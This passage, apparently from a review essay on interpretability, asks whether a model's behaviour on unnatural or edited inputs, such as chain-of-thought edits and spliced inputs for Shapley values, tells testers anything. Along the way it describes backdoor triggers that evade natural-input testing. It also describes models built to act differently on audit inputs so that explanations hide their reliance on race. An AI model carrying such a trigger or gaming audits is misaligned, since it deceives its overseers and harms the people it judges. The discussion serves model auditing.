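| Marginalising | Combines the predictions over words that another model suggests |

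They trained ten copies each of two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, the same words for every method, and treated lost accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered input was. Accuracy fell least with the attention mask and the placeholder. The largest gap between the better of these two and the third-best method ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. On one task, accuracy was up to 10 points lower with the zero vector than with the placeholder.

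Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it is the only one of the five that fills the gap with plausible words. But those words are also evidence about the correct answer. If "a gorgeous movie" in a review becomes "a dull movie", the model should change its answer, however familiar the sentence is. Accuracy is therefore a questionable measure of unfamiliarity when the replacement has a meaning of its own.

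Hase and colleagues propose a remedy called *Counterfactual Training*. The developer adds a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but at least half of the words removed at random. This improved accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods, but lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by an average of 0.7 points. Unlike ROAR, the method lets a tester explain individual decisions of the deployed model, provided that the developer trained that model this way from the beginning.

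Counterfactual Training also changed the metrics a great deal. On a set of logical inference problems, random search could find small groups of words that fully preserved an ordinary model's confidence. For models with Counterfactual Training, the best groups the search found lost about 15 points of confidence. Hase and colleagues attribute the ordinary models' seeming easier to explain to the unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find some combination of words that sends confidence to an extreme.

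### Filling in the missing features

A more mathematical version of the dispute concerns *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. Suppose that a team earns a sum together and wants to divide it fairly. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase when they join. Since the increase may depend on who is already there, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of joining:

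φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all groups S that leave out member i, n is the size of the team, and v(S) is what group S would earn alone. When the formula is used to explain a model's output, the features are the team members and the output is the amount to divide.

The difficulty lies in v(S), because a model cannot run on only some of its features. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, distinguish two ways to fill in the rest:

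v_off(S) = average of f(x_S, x′) with x′ drawn from p(x′)

v_on(S) = average of f(x_S, x′) with x′ drawn from p(x′ | x_S)

Here f is the model, x_S holds the features that are present, and x′ supplies the missing ones. The off-manifold version takes the missing features from any data point, while the on-manifold version takes them only from points that fit the features present. To remove a very tall man's weight, the off-manifold version may replace it with a small child's, while the on-manifold version replaces it with the weight of another person of his height.

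Frye and colleagues tested both on synthetic data for which they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. Every point had a hidden value of 0 or 1, and in 99% of the points all 20 features were noisy readings of that value. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to identify the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features.

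A quarter of the off-manifold explanations were wrong with minimal noise, rising to two thirds with noise of standard deviation 0.15. The on-manifold error rate was far lower throughout.

Splicing two ordinary points together creates the outliers. If an ordinary point has all of its features near 0 and some are replaced with values from another ordinary point, then half the time the new values are near 1, and the spliced point has some features near 0 and others near 1. The detector is designed to flag this disagreement between features, so it reports an outlier. The calculation then spreads credit for the outlier over the features that came from the second point.

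The detector is arguably right to classify the spliced points as outliers, although Frye and colleagues present this as uncontrolled behaviour away from the data. The mistake is to treat that output as evidence about a different question. An unnatural input can therefore spoil a check even when the model handles it sensibly and accidents of initialisation play no part.

Staying on the manifold also has drawbacks. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Its off-manifold Shapley value for sex was zero, while the on-manifold values for the two networks were similar. They regard the zero as a failure because other columns can act as proxies for sex and the bias remains. But the on-manifold value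 can credit a feature the network never uses if that feature is correlated with ones it does use. This is a serious defect for a tester who wants to know what the model computes, and the defence of off-manifold queries starts from it.

Neither version has become the standard. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two agree in general only when features are independent, and they ask researchers to report which they used. An explanation also does not seem to need realistic inputs to be readable. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a variant that draws every missing feature separately as the clearest, even though drawing features this way makes impossible combinations even more common.

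### Equal scores, different models

The two census networks are hard to tell apart on real people but differ on spliced ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that this is normal in machine learning. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

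D'Amour and colleagues give a simple example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, so early case counts cannot distinguish the two pairs. In their simulations, parameters that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

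To see if the same happens in large networks, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of photographs from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

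This is the best evidence for the strong form of the view. If the seed alone can change how a network responds to a pixelated image, then the response is partly accidental, as Hase and colleagues supposed. D'Amour and colleagues connect this to a lack of positivity, meaning that the training data contain too few of the cases that would distinguish one candidate model from another.

The spread was smaller for some changes to the images, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points when brightness was altered. It also appeared on ordinary inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT models to judge how similar two sentences are, and compared everyday sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". The models were about equally good at the task, but the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged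 from 0.3 to 0.7. Dependence on the seed shows that the training data did not determine how the models would behave, which can happen with natural inputs too.

Language models show a similar pattern between common and rare words. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models that differed only in their seeds, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models' predictions came to agree on frequent words, but on infrequent words they ended training further apart than they had started. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest did not. If that trend continued up to the far larger models in use today, chance differences in training would explain less of their behaviour, but results from models this small can't establish whether it does.

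### Distortion that a linear correction can undo

The strong form of the view implies that a network's response to a damaged input has little to do with its ordinary reasoning. A recent result from medical imaging suggests that the effect of the damage can be more superficial. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. If the tester blacks out irrelevant parts of the scan, the network answers "healthy", though the tumour is still visible. A check of whether those parts matter would fail.

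The errors consistently lean towards "healthy", and Sridhar and colleagues largely corrected this bias without changing the network. They fitted a linear adjustment to its output scores so that its answers on damaged scans matched its answers on the intact ones. Across medical images, text and tables, this worked about as well as retraining or redesigning the model, and sometimes better. A linear adjustment cannot recover information that the scores have lost, so the scores must often have retained at least some information about the tumour even as they shifted towards the wrong answer. In such cases the check fails because the input is unnatural, but the network's ordinary processing has not simply broken down.

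Other networks do seem to rely on different internal features when an image is altered. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, studied the *insertion* test, which restores an image's pixels in order of importance and tracks how soon the prediction returns. They searched directly for the highest-scoring orderings, then disabled the internal channels that had supported the prediction on the intact image. The optimised orderings kept about 80% of their score, compared with 36% to 46% for most existing methods. Starting from an all-black image, the same search made six networks predict a requested class in 93% to 100% of cases. A bad explanation can therefore pass this test through features that the original image never activated.

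With large language models, a damaged prompt may also trigger behaviour unrelated to the task. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives refusal as an example. If a model refuses to answer a garbled question, its output changes, and a simple scoring rule would count the missing words as important.

### When "unnatural" can excuse a failure

This view is weak if it relies only on the input being new to the model. Nearly every intervention produces a new input, but nearly every long prompt from an ordinary user is new too. If novelty were enough to dismiss a failed check, almost no failed check could count against a model. Someone who blames the input has to show how unnatural it was and that this affected the result.

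An easy way to test whether unnatural inputs explain a result is to change the method of intervention. Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations for seven language models twice, once by deleting the words outside the explanation and once by replacing them with words from other texts. They scored each explanation by how often it beat random sets of words of the same size. For a Llama model on logical inference problems, an explanation based on attention won 86% of the time with deletion and 43% with replacement, so its apparent success depended on the method. For a Qwen model on the same problems, both figures were about 77%, which would be hard to attribute to one kind of unnatural input.

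In five of the 28 such comparisons, the choice of method moved the result over the threshold for positive evidence. On short texts, the median gap was only 1.7 points. Most verdicts appear to stay the same when the method changes, but a few appear to be badly wrong, and nobody can tell which without trying a second method. These results don't justify dismissing removal tests in general.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested individual steps of written reasoning from ten leading models. They compared their method, which uses random sets of words as a control, with an older benchmark that has no such control. The older benchmark often gave high scores only because removing any text made the output worse. Removing the same amount of text at random did just as much harm.

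Testers can also measure the shift. Sridhar and colleagues compare how often a model gives each answer on intact and damaged inputs, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Zhang and McMillan measure how far the internal activations move from those on the intact image, and how much of a score survives when they disable the original channels. They concede that the second measure has no threshold above which a result stops counting. Computing it also requires setting channels to zero, which can itself create an unnatural state.

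Fine-tuning is another way to test whether unfamiliar inputs cause a failure. *F-Fidelity* (2024) trains the model further on inputs with random parts missing, then limits how much the tester may remove so that the test inputs stay within the range covered by that training. If a failure disappears after such training, unfamiliarity may have caused it. But the training may also have taught the model to rely on different features, a problem ROAR shares. Basu and Chakraborty object that the result describes a model trained to handle damaged inputs, while an auditor needs to know about the model in use.

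If unfamiliarity explains a failed check, the failure should become rarer as the edit becomes more natural, and it should vary between copies of a model that differ only in their random seeds. Few people can afford to train fifty copies of a large language model, so most of the evidence has to come from varying the edit. In the apple puzzle, a tester could introduce the wrong 7 in several ways, including through a mistake the model sometimes makes on its own. If the model silently returned to 8 every time, it would be hard to attribute the failure to strange text.

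## The case that behaviour on unnatural inputs still counts

A trained model is a function that gives an output for every input it can accept, including inputs that nobody will submit, so its response to an odd input is as much a fact about the model as its response to an ordinary one. Chance in training may have shaped that response, as the fifty copies of ResNet-50 suggest. But people use one particular copy, and whoever approves that copy needs to know what it does.

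Unusual inputs can also help decide between explanations that fit ordinary inputs equally well. Psychologists study illusions, which are contrived pictures, because they can reveal how ordinary vision works. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of inputs designed to fool models, notes that illusions have been called "the psychologists' microelectrode" and suggests studying networks in a similar way. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes comparing two models of human vision by generating images that the models classify differently, then asking people to classify them. People's answers cannot agree with both models, so each image is evidence against at least one.

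### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. In the data they are always equal, with half the cases (0, 0) and half (1, 1). The model returns x₁ and makes no use of x₂. At least four simple rules fit everything that ever happens:

| Rule | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Return x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
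| Return 1 if both inputs are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Return 1 if either input is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More natural data would not distinguish the rules, because they differ only on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur naturally. Testing the system on those two inputs shows which rule it follows.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example against on-manifold explanations. Take the input (1, 1). The model returns 1, its average output is 1/2, and the Shapley values have to divide the difference of 1/2 between the features by averaging over both orders of joining. On-manifold, either feature alone reveals the other and raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, so whichever joins second adds nothing:

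on-manifold: φ₁ = ½(½ + 0) = ¼, φ₂ = ½(½ + 0) = ¼

Off-manifold, x₁ is still 0 half the time when only x₂ is present. The expected output stays at 1/2, so x₂ adds nothing in either position:

off-manifold: φ₁ = ½(½ + ½) = ½, φ₂ = ½(0 + 0) = 0

The on-manifold version gives credit to a feature that the model never uses. The off-manifold version avoids this error only because it runs the model on impossible inputs.

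Janzing and colleagues' general argument is that explaining a model's output is a causal question. It asks how the output would change if somebody set an input to a certain value. They separate the real feature, such as a person's weight, from the number that somebody enters into the program. Seeing that x₂ is 1 tells us that x₁ is 1 as well, but typing a 1 into the second field does nothing to the first. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that somebody sets instead of observing, the quantity they want is:

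E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X′)]

Here Y is the output, S is the set of inputs that the tester fixes, and the right-hand side is the off-manifold v(S). Fixing those inputs breaks their correlation with the remaining inputs, X′, but keeps the correlations within X′. The tester doesn't need to know why height and weight are correlated in the world, only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program.

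This reversed the usual account of SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values. Its creators had justified it with the on-manifold formula and used the off-manifold one as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the off-manifold formula gives the right quantity, and that attempts to improve on it made the results worse.

They also tested both versions on linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, and found the off-manifold values more accurate. This adds little to the argument, because the off-manifold formula gives exactly that quantity for a linear model. Someone who prefers on-manifold values would reject the definition.

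### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that off-manifold and on-manifold values each answer a legitimate question. Off-manifold values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses. On-manifold values spread credit over features that carry the same information, which makes them true to the data.

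"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues for being true to the model with the example of a bank that refuses someone a loan. The paper trains a simple model on records from a lending site to predict who will default. For each applicant, it ranks the features by either off-manifold or on-manifold Shapley values, then sets up to ten of the top-ranked features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the off-manifold ranking. The on-manifold ranking included features that were merely correlated with the ones the model used, so changing them did not lower the predicted risk.

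To illustrate being true to the data, Chen and colleagues used an example from biology. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a sparse model to predict it. Such a model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, but a biologist cares about the ignored genes too. On-manifold values recovered more of the 40 genes than off-manifold values did. However, the researchers got similar results off-manifold by fitting a model that itself shares weight among correlated genes. This took seconds, while the on-manifold calculation took six hours.

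In a third example, they predicted deaths within five years from health survey data, using a model that did not take body mass index as an input. On-manifold values still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with waist size and other inputs. That helps an auditor looking for proxies, as in Frye and colleagues' census data, but not a tester who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

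Not everyone accepts this division of labour. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute in which Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured on-manifold values for risk management, arguing that the alternative gives implausibly large credit to highly correlated features.

Consistency checks of written reasoning usually test whether the model took its answer from the text. In the apple puzzle, the 3 in the question and the 3 in the written step are like x₁ and x₂. While they match, the answer alone cannot show which one the model used. To find out, a tester has to edit the text so that they differ, and this same conflict makes the text unnatural.

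### What adversarial examples reveal

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these errors come from patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as flukes of high-dimensional spaces or of limited training data.

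They define a feature as a function h that assigns a number to each image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it is correlated with the label:

E[y · h(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly useful* if it stays correlated when an adversary makes the worst small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · h(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust* feature is useful, but an adversary can remove or reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour the shape of an ear over an invisible pattern that predicts the label just as well.

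To show that such features exist, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of, say, a dog until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did the same for the whole training set, giving each image a new class. To a person, the resulting pictures just look mislabelled. They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new networks should have learned nothing useful.

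| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10%. The 43.7% is in some ways more striking because all dogs in that version received the same wrong label. A network could have learned to call anything dog-shaped a cat, and would then have failed on real dogs. Instead, the invisible patterns often had more influence on the network's answers than the visible ones.

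This complicates the diagnosis of brittleness, which assumes that some features should not matter. The patterns matter a good deal for predicting the label, and the demand that the network ignore them comes from people. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model that relies on such features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which standard networks do worse than networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which suggests that non-robust features can mislead a network without any adversary.

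### Features, bugs and seeds

Ilyas and colleagues conceded in a footnote that some adversarial examples might have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many do in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with broadly similar results, 62.0% and 33.4%. Then they trained four more copies of the attacked network with different random seeds and checked whether each adversarial image also changed the copies' outputs. If it did, the attack had probably used a pattern in the data that all the copies had learned. They called the remaining images *adversarial bugs*, because each exploits a blind spot of one particular network.

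When the attacker could alter each pixel by at most 3 steps out of 255, about 40% of successful attacks barely changed the other copies' outputs. At 8 steps, only 0.2% did. Bugs were also more fragile than the other attacks. After a random flip, crop, rotation or change of colour, about 86% of images designed not to fool the copies went back to their original class, while 95% of ordinary adversarial images stayed in the wrong one. Networks trained on relabelled bugs did no better than chance on one version of the dataset and slightly worse than chance on the other.

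If a failure on an unnatural input recurs across seeds, it probably reflects something the model learned from its training data. A failure that doesn't recur is weak evidence of what the model relies on for ordinary inputs.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful the invisible patterns are. They trained networks on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary training on labels and three methods that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. They scored each set of features by its accuracy relative to natural images, under the method where it did worst. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

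That is a reasonable objection to calling the patterns real properties of dogs and cats, but a weaker one to using adversarial examples to study a given model. A classifier that learned from labels may depend on a pattern that would be useless to a network trained some other way, and a tester who wants to understand that classifier still needs to know about the pattern.

### Shortcuts that ordinary tests miss

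The same problem arises with patterns that people can see. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using images in which stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (stars are bigger) or by position, and testing it on similar images would not reveal which rule it uses. When the researchers moved the objects around, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned position.

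Geirhos and colleagues think a strange input makes a good test only if it differs clearly from the training data, has a well-defined intended answer and poses a task that is hard for current models. White noise doesn't qualify because it has no right answer.

Later work has qualified one of their main examples, the finding that image networks rely on texture and largely ignore overall shape. The evidence was that networks shown pictures combining one object's shape with another's texture tended to go by the texture, for example calling a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a preference in a forced choice need not show what a network depends on in ordinary pictures. The texture also had an unfair advantage because it covered the background, and it contained bits of shape.

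They instead suppressed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, 83% when they shuffled large patches to disrupt overall shape, and only 28% when they shuffled smaller patches, which also disrupted local shape. In that last condition, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. This suggests that the standard network relies mostly on local shape. But a shuffled photograph is also an unnatural input, and some of the lost accuracy may come from its strangeness, as it did when Hooker and colleagues blanked out pixels. Both experiments revealed something about the network, and the mistake was to treat a result about conflicting cues as evidence of what the network normally relies on.

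D'Amour and colleagues add that some shortcuts come from the data. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones, and any accurate network trained on those images would tend to do the same. Other shortcuts depend on the random seed, so a tester cannot learn about these shortcuts in one copy by studying another.

### Hidden triggers and rare conditions

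Somebody who can tamper with a model's training can give it a *backdoor*, so that it behaves normally unless the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a meaningless pattern, which a tester who uses only natural inputs will almost certainly miss. If it appears in one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 99% chance of missing it. A service that handles ten million requests would still receive it about ten times, and an attacker who knows the trigger can use it at any time.

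A check confined to natural inputs therefore cannot rule out a backdoor, but any particular unnatural check may not find one either. Deleting random words from a prompt is no more likely to produce a secret phrase than ordinary use is, so the tester has to search for inputs that change the model's behaviour.

Inputs that are rare in testing can also be common in use. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used the pneumonia rate there to make its predictions. Scans that were off distribution for the developers were ordinary for doctors at the new hospitals. The same can be true of text that language models receive from tools and strangers.

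### From the function to the process

None of this establishes how a model handles ordinary inputs. A programmer can explain why a program printed a certain result by examining only the lines that ran, but finding a backdoor also requires examining lines that have not run yet. Similarly, an unnatural input may activate pathways in a model that ordinary inputs never reach, like the hidden ones that Grant and colleagues warn about.

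People can deliberately exploit the difference between a model's behaviour on natural and unnatural inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes models, built by Slack and colleagues, that base their decisions about real people entirely on a sensitive feature such as race. The models behave differently on the spliced inputs that off-manifold explanations use, so those explanations assign no importance to race. Although the explanations are correct about the function as a whole, they are badly wrong about how it treats real people.

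Blöbaum and Minorics had been Janzing's co-authors, and with Taufiq they propose a compromise. They still set features by intervention, but they discard any resulting input that falls outside Z, the region where natural data lie:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

This protects the explanation from tampering outside Z, and Taufiq and colleagues found it less sensitive to correlations than earlier on-manifold methods. The method cannot help when two features always agree, because it discards the inputs that could separate them. If a tester sets x₂ to 1 and discards (0, 1), only (1, 1) remains, and each feature gets 1/4 again.

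Even complete knowledge of the function a program computes may not reveal how the program computes it. For example, the program "if x₁ and x₂ are equal, return x₂; otherwise return x₁" gives the same output as "return x₁" on all four inputs, so the off-manifold Shapley value of x₂ is zero. Yet on every input that occurs naturally, the first program returns the value it read from x₂. No score that depends only on inputs and outputs can distinguish the two programs.

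The apple puzzle has the same structure, with the question as x₁ and the written step as x₂. A model that ignores the written step and works from the question will answer 8 after the edit, and so will a model that uses the step when it matches the question and otherwise works from the question. The failed check refutes the claim that the model follows its written steps whatever they say, but not the narrower claim that it follows them on ordinary runs, when the steps are its own and agree with the question.

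Ilyas and colleagues could draw conclusions about ordinary inputs because they tested their new networks on unaltered photographs. A tester who edits a chain of thought needs a comparable link to ordinary inputs, such as evidence that the model processes the edited text the same way as it does its own.

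## What causal inference says about interventions far from the data

Statisticians faced interventions far from the data long before researchers began editing chains of thought. Doctors ask what a drug would do for patients who never receive it, and political scientists ask how Canada would have fared as an autocracy. Causal inference has fairly exact results on when observed data are enough to answer such questions, and several ways to proceed when they aren't.

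### Treatments that never occur

Suppose doctors at a hospital give a drug to some patients with healthy kidneys but never to patients with kidney disease. Researchers can compare treated and untreated patients with healthy kidneys, and if the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference in their outcomes is the drug's effect. They can't make this comparison for patients with kidney disease because none were treated. The hospital's records would look the same whether the drug would cure all of these patients or kill them all.

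Positivity is the requirement that excludes such cases. For a treatment that can come in any dose, Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, write it as:

if f(l) ≠ 0, then f(a | l) > 0, for all a and l

Here l is a patient's characteristics and a is a dose. f(l) is how common those characteristics are, and f(a | l) is how common the dose is among patients who have them. In words, every kind of patient in the population must have some chance of getting every dose being compared.

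A violation is *deterministic* if some patients cannot get a treatment at all, and *stochastic* if they could get it but few or none of those in the data did. Ring and Schomaker think that deterministic violations are extremely rare, because a few people get a treatment even when it is illegal or medically inadvisable for them. Either way, the researcher has too few cases. When the treatment is a dose, such gaps are unavoidable, because a dose can take more values than any study has patients. The researcher then has to rely on similar cases, and decide how similar they must be and how many are enough.

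Estimating a case's outcome from cases that differ from it requires an assumption about how the outcome changes from one case to another. If many records match the case exactly, a researcher can average their outcomes and needs no such assumption, as King and Zeng explain in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006). Without exact matches or any such assumption, a researcher can learn nothing about the case from the data except in special circumstances.

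### How far two good models can disagree

With American data, a political scientist can reasonably estimate how far a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same formula also gives an estimate for a rise of 200 points, with a wider confidence interval, but that interval is valid only if the formula still holds at 200 points, which no observation can confirm. King and Zeng call an answer *model dependent* if it changes a lot between models that fit the data about equally well. They prove that answers can become more model dependent as the question gets further from the data.

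Let g₁ and g₂ be two such models, each a formula that predicts an outcome from an input. Let X* be a point in the data and x the point that the question concerns. The proof needs three assumptions:

g₁(X*) ≈ g₂(X*)

|g₁(x) − g₁(X*)| ≤ L₁ · |x − X*|

|g₂(x) − g₂(X*)| ≤ L₂ · |x − X*|

The models agree at X*, and the constants L₁ and L₂ limit how steeply each can rise or fall. These limits must hold throughout a region that contains the data, the point x and everything between them.

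The proof starts by adding and subtracting the two models' values at X*, which leaves their difference at x unchanged:

g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(X*)] − [g₂(x) − g₂(X*)] + [g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)]

A sum can be no larger than the sizes of its parts added together, so:

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ |g₁(x) − g₁(X*)| + |g₂(x) − g₂(X*)| + |g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)|

The slope caps limit two of these parts, and the last is about zero because the models agree at X*. This leaves:

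|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · |x − X*|

For example, let g₁(x) = x and g₂(x) = x², and suppose all the data lie between 0 and 1. In that range the models differ by at most 0.25, at x = 0.5, so noisy data may not distinguish them. At x = 10 one predicts 10 and the other 100, a difference of 90. To compare this with the bound, take X* = 1, where the models agree. The slope of g₁ is always 1, so L₁ = 1. The slope of g₂ is 2x, which reaches 20 at x = 10, so L₂ = 20. The bound is (1 + 20) × 9 = 189, well above the actual difference of 90.

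Someone who knew only the data might set L₂ to 2, since g₂ is never steeper than that between 0 and 1. The bound would then be (1 + 2) × 9 = 27, which is far too low. The slope caps are therefore assumptions about a region without data, and a researcher can't use the bound to work out how wrong a distant prediction is. The bound is also only an upper limit, since two models may agree far from the data. But it shows why a good fit to the data protects less against error as the distance grows.

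### Testing whether a question is too far away

King and Zeng use the *convex hull* of the data to detect distant questions without having to choose any models. For one variable, the hull is everything between the smallest and largest values. For two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points, and for three, it is the space inside shrink-wrap around them. Answering a question inside the hull is interpolation, and answering one outside it is extrapolation.

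With many variables, a computer would take far too long to map the hull. King and Zeng avoid this by asking whether the point x is a weighted average of the data points:

x = Σ wᵢXᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

A point x is inside the convex hull of the data if it is a weighted average of the data points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Standard software can check in seconds whether such weights exist. The test can catch unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, if two inputs always agree and the data are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the hull is the line segment between them. The point (1, 0) lies outside it, although 0 and 1 are both common values of each input.

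The convex hull test can miss a gap in the middle of the data. If the points form a ring, the ring's centre is inside the hull but may be far from every point. So King and Zeng also measure distance. To compare two cases, they divide the difference on each variable by that variable's range and average the results. They then report the share of the data that is close to the case in question.

They applied both tests to a standard question in political science, what difference democracy makes. Their data covered countries year by year, with variables such as infant mortality, openness to trade and population density. Making Poland an autocracy in 1990 was inside the hull, because the data included autocracies that resembled Poland in other ways, but making Canada an autocracy in 1996 was outside it. When they switched every full democracy to autocracy and every autocracy to full democracy,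 only 28.4% of the 5,814 cases stayed inside. The figure was 17.6% for autocracies that became full democracies, and on average only 2.4% of the data were close to the imagined case. They conclude that most findings about the effects of democracy depend more on the choice of model than on evidence.

Sambanis and Michaelides objected in 2008 that the hull test was too conservative. King and Zeng (2009) report in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that these critics wanted to count a question as extrapolation only if it fell outside the support of the population, meaning all the values the population could produce. The critics also ran simulations with treated and untreated groups from the same population, and found that more cases fell outside the hull as the sample shrank or the number of variables grew. They considered this a defect of the test.

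King and Zeng reply that the support depends on what the researcher assumes. Suppose the data consist of the values 0, 1 and 3. If a researcher assumes that they come from a Poisson distribution, which can produce any whole number from zero up, then 200 is within the support and would count as safe. A normal distribution can produce any number, so under that assumption nothing would be an extrapolation. They also reran the simulations and found that the average distance from a case to its nearest match in the other group grew in the same conditions. The test was therefore responding to a real shortage of comparable cases. With ten variables divided into ten bands each, putting one observation in every combination would take ten billion observations.

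The reply is convincing about support, because knowing that a value could occur does not tell us what would happen if it did. But the objection is partly right, since a question can fail the hull test and still have a reliable answer. Astronomers predict eclipses for dates far beyond their records because they have good reason to trust their equations. King and Zeng accept that their measures may be too conservative for a researcher who knows the right form of the model, but they think hardly any social scientist knows it.

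### Asking a question the data can answer

Researchers who find a positivity problem often change the question. They may *trim* the data to the region of overlap, where both treated and untreated cases exist. At the hospital, this means estimating the drug's effect only for patients with healthy kidneys. The estimate becomes more reliable, but it no longer describes everyone the researchers set out to study. Crump and colleagues acknowledged this in the title of their 2006 paper on trimming, *Moving the Goalposts*.

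It is also possible to keep all the patients and imagine a milder treatment. Ring and Schomaker describe three ways to set the dose A:

| Type of intervention | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | A = a | Everyone gets 5 grams |
| Dynamic | A = d(l) | Women get 5 grams and men get 3 |
| Modified treatment policy | A = d(l, a_obs) | Everyone gets a tenth less than their usual dose |

Here d is the rule that sets the dose and a_obs is the dose the patient took. Positivity has to hold only for the combinations the rule produces. In the last example, a patient on 50 milligrams moves to 45, and the records probably contain similar patients who took about that much. There is no need to estimate what 500 milligrams would have done to this patient.

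The statistician Edward Kennedy goes further with *incremental* interventions, which change the odds of treatment without forcing anyone to take it. If a patient's usual chance of treatment is π, multiplying the odds by δ gives a new chance of:

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

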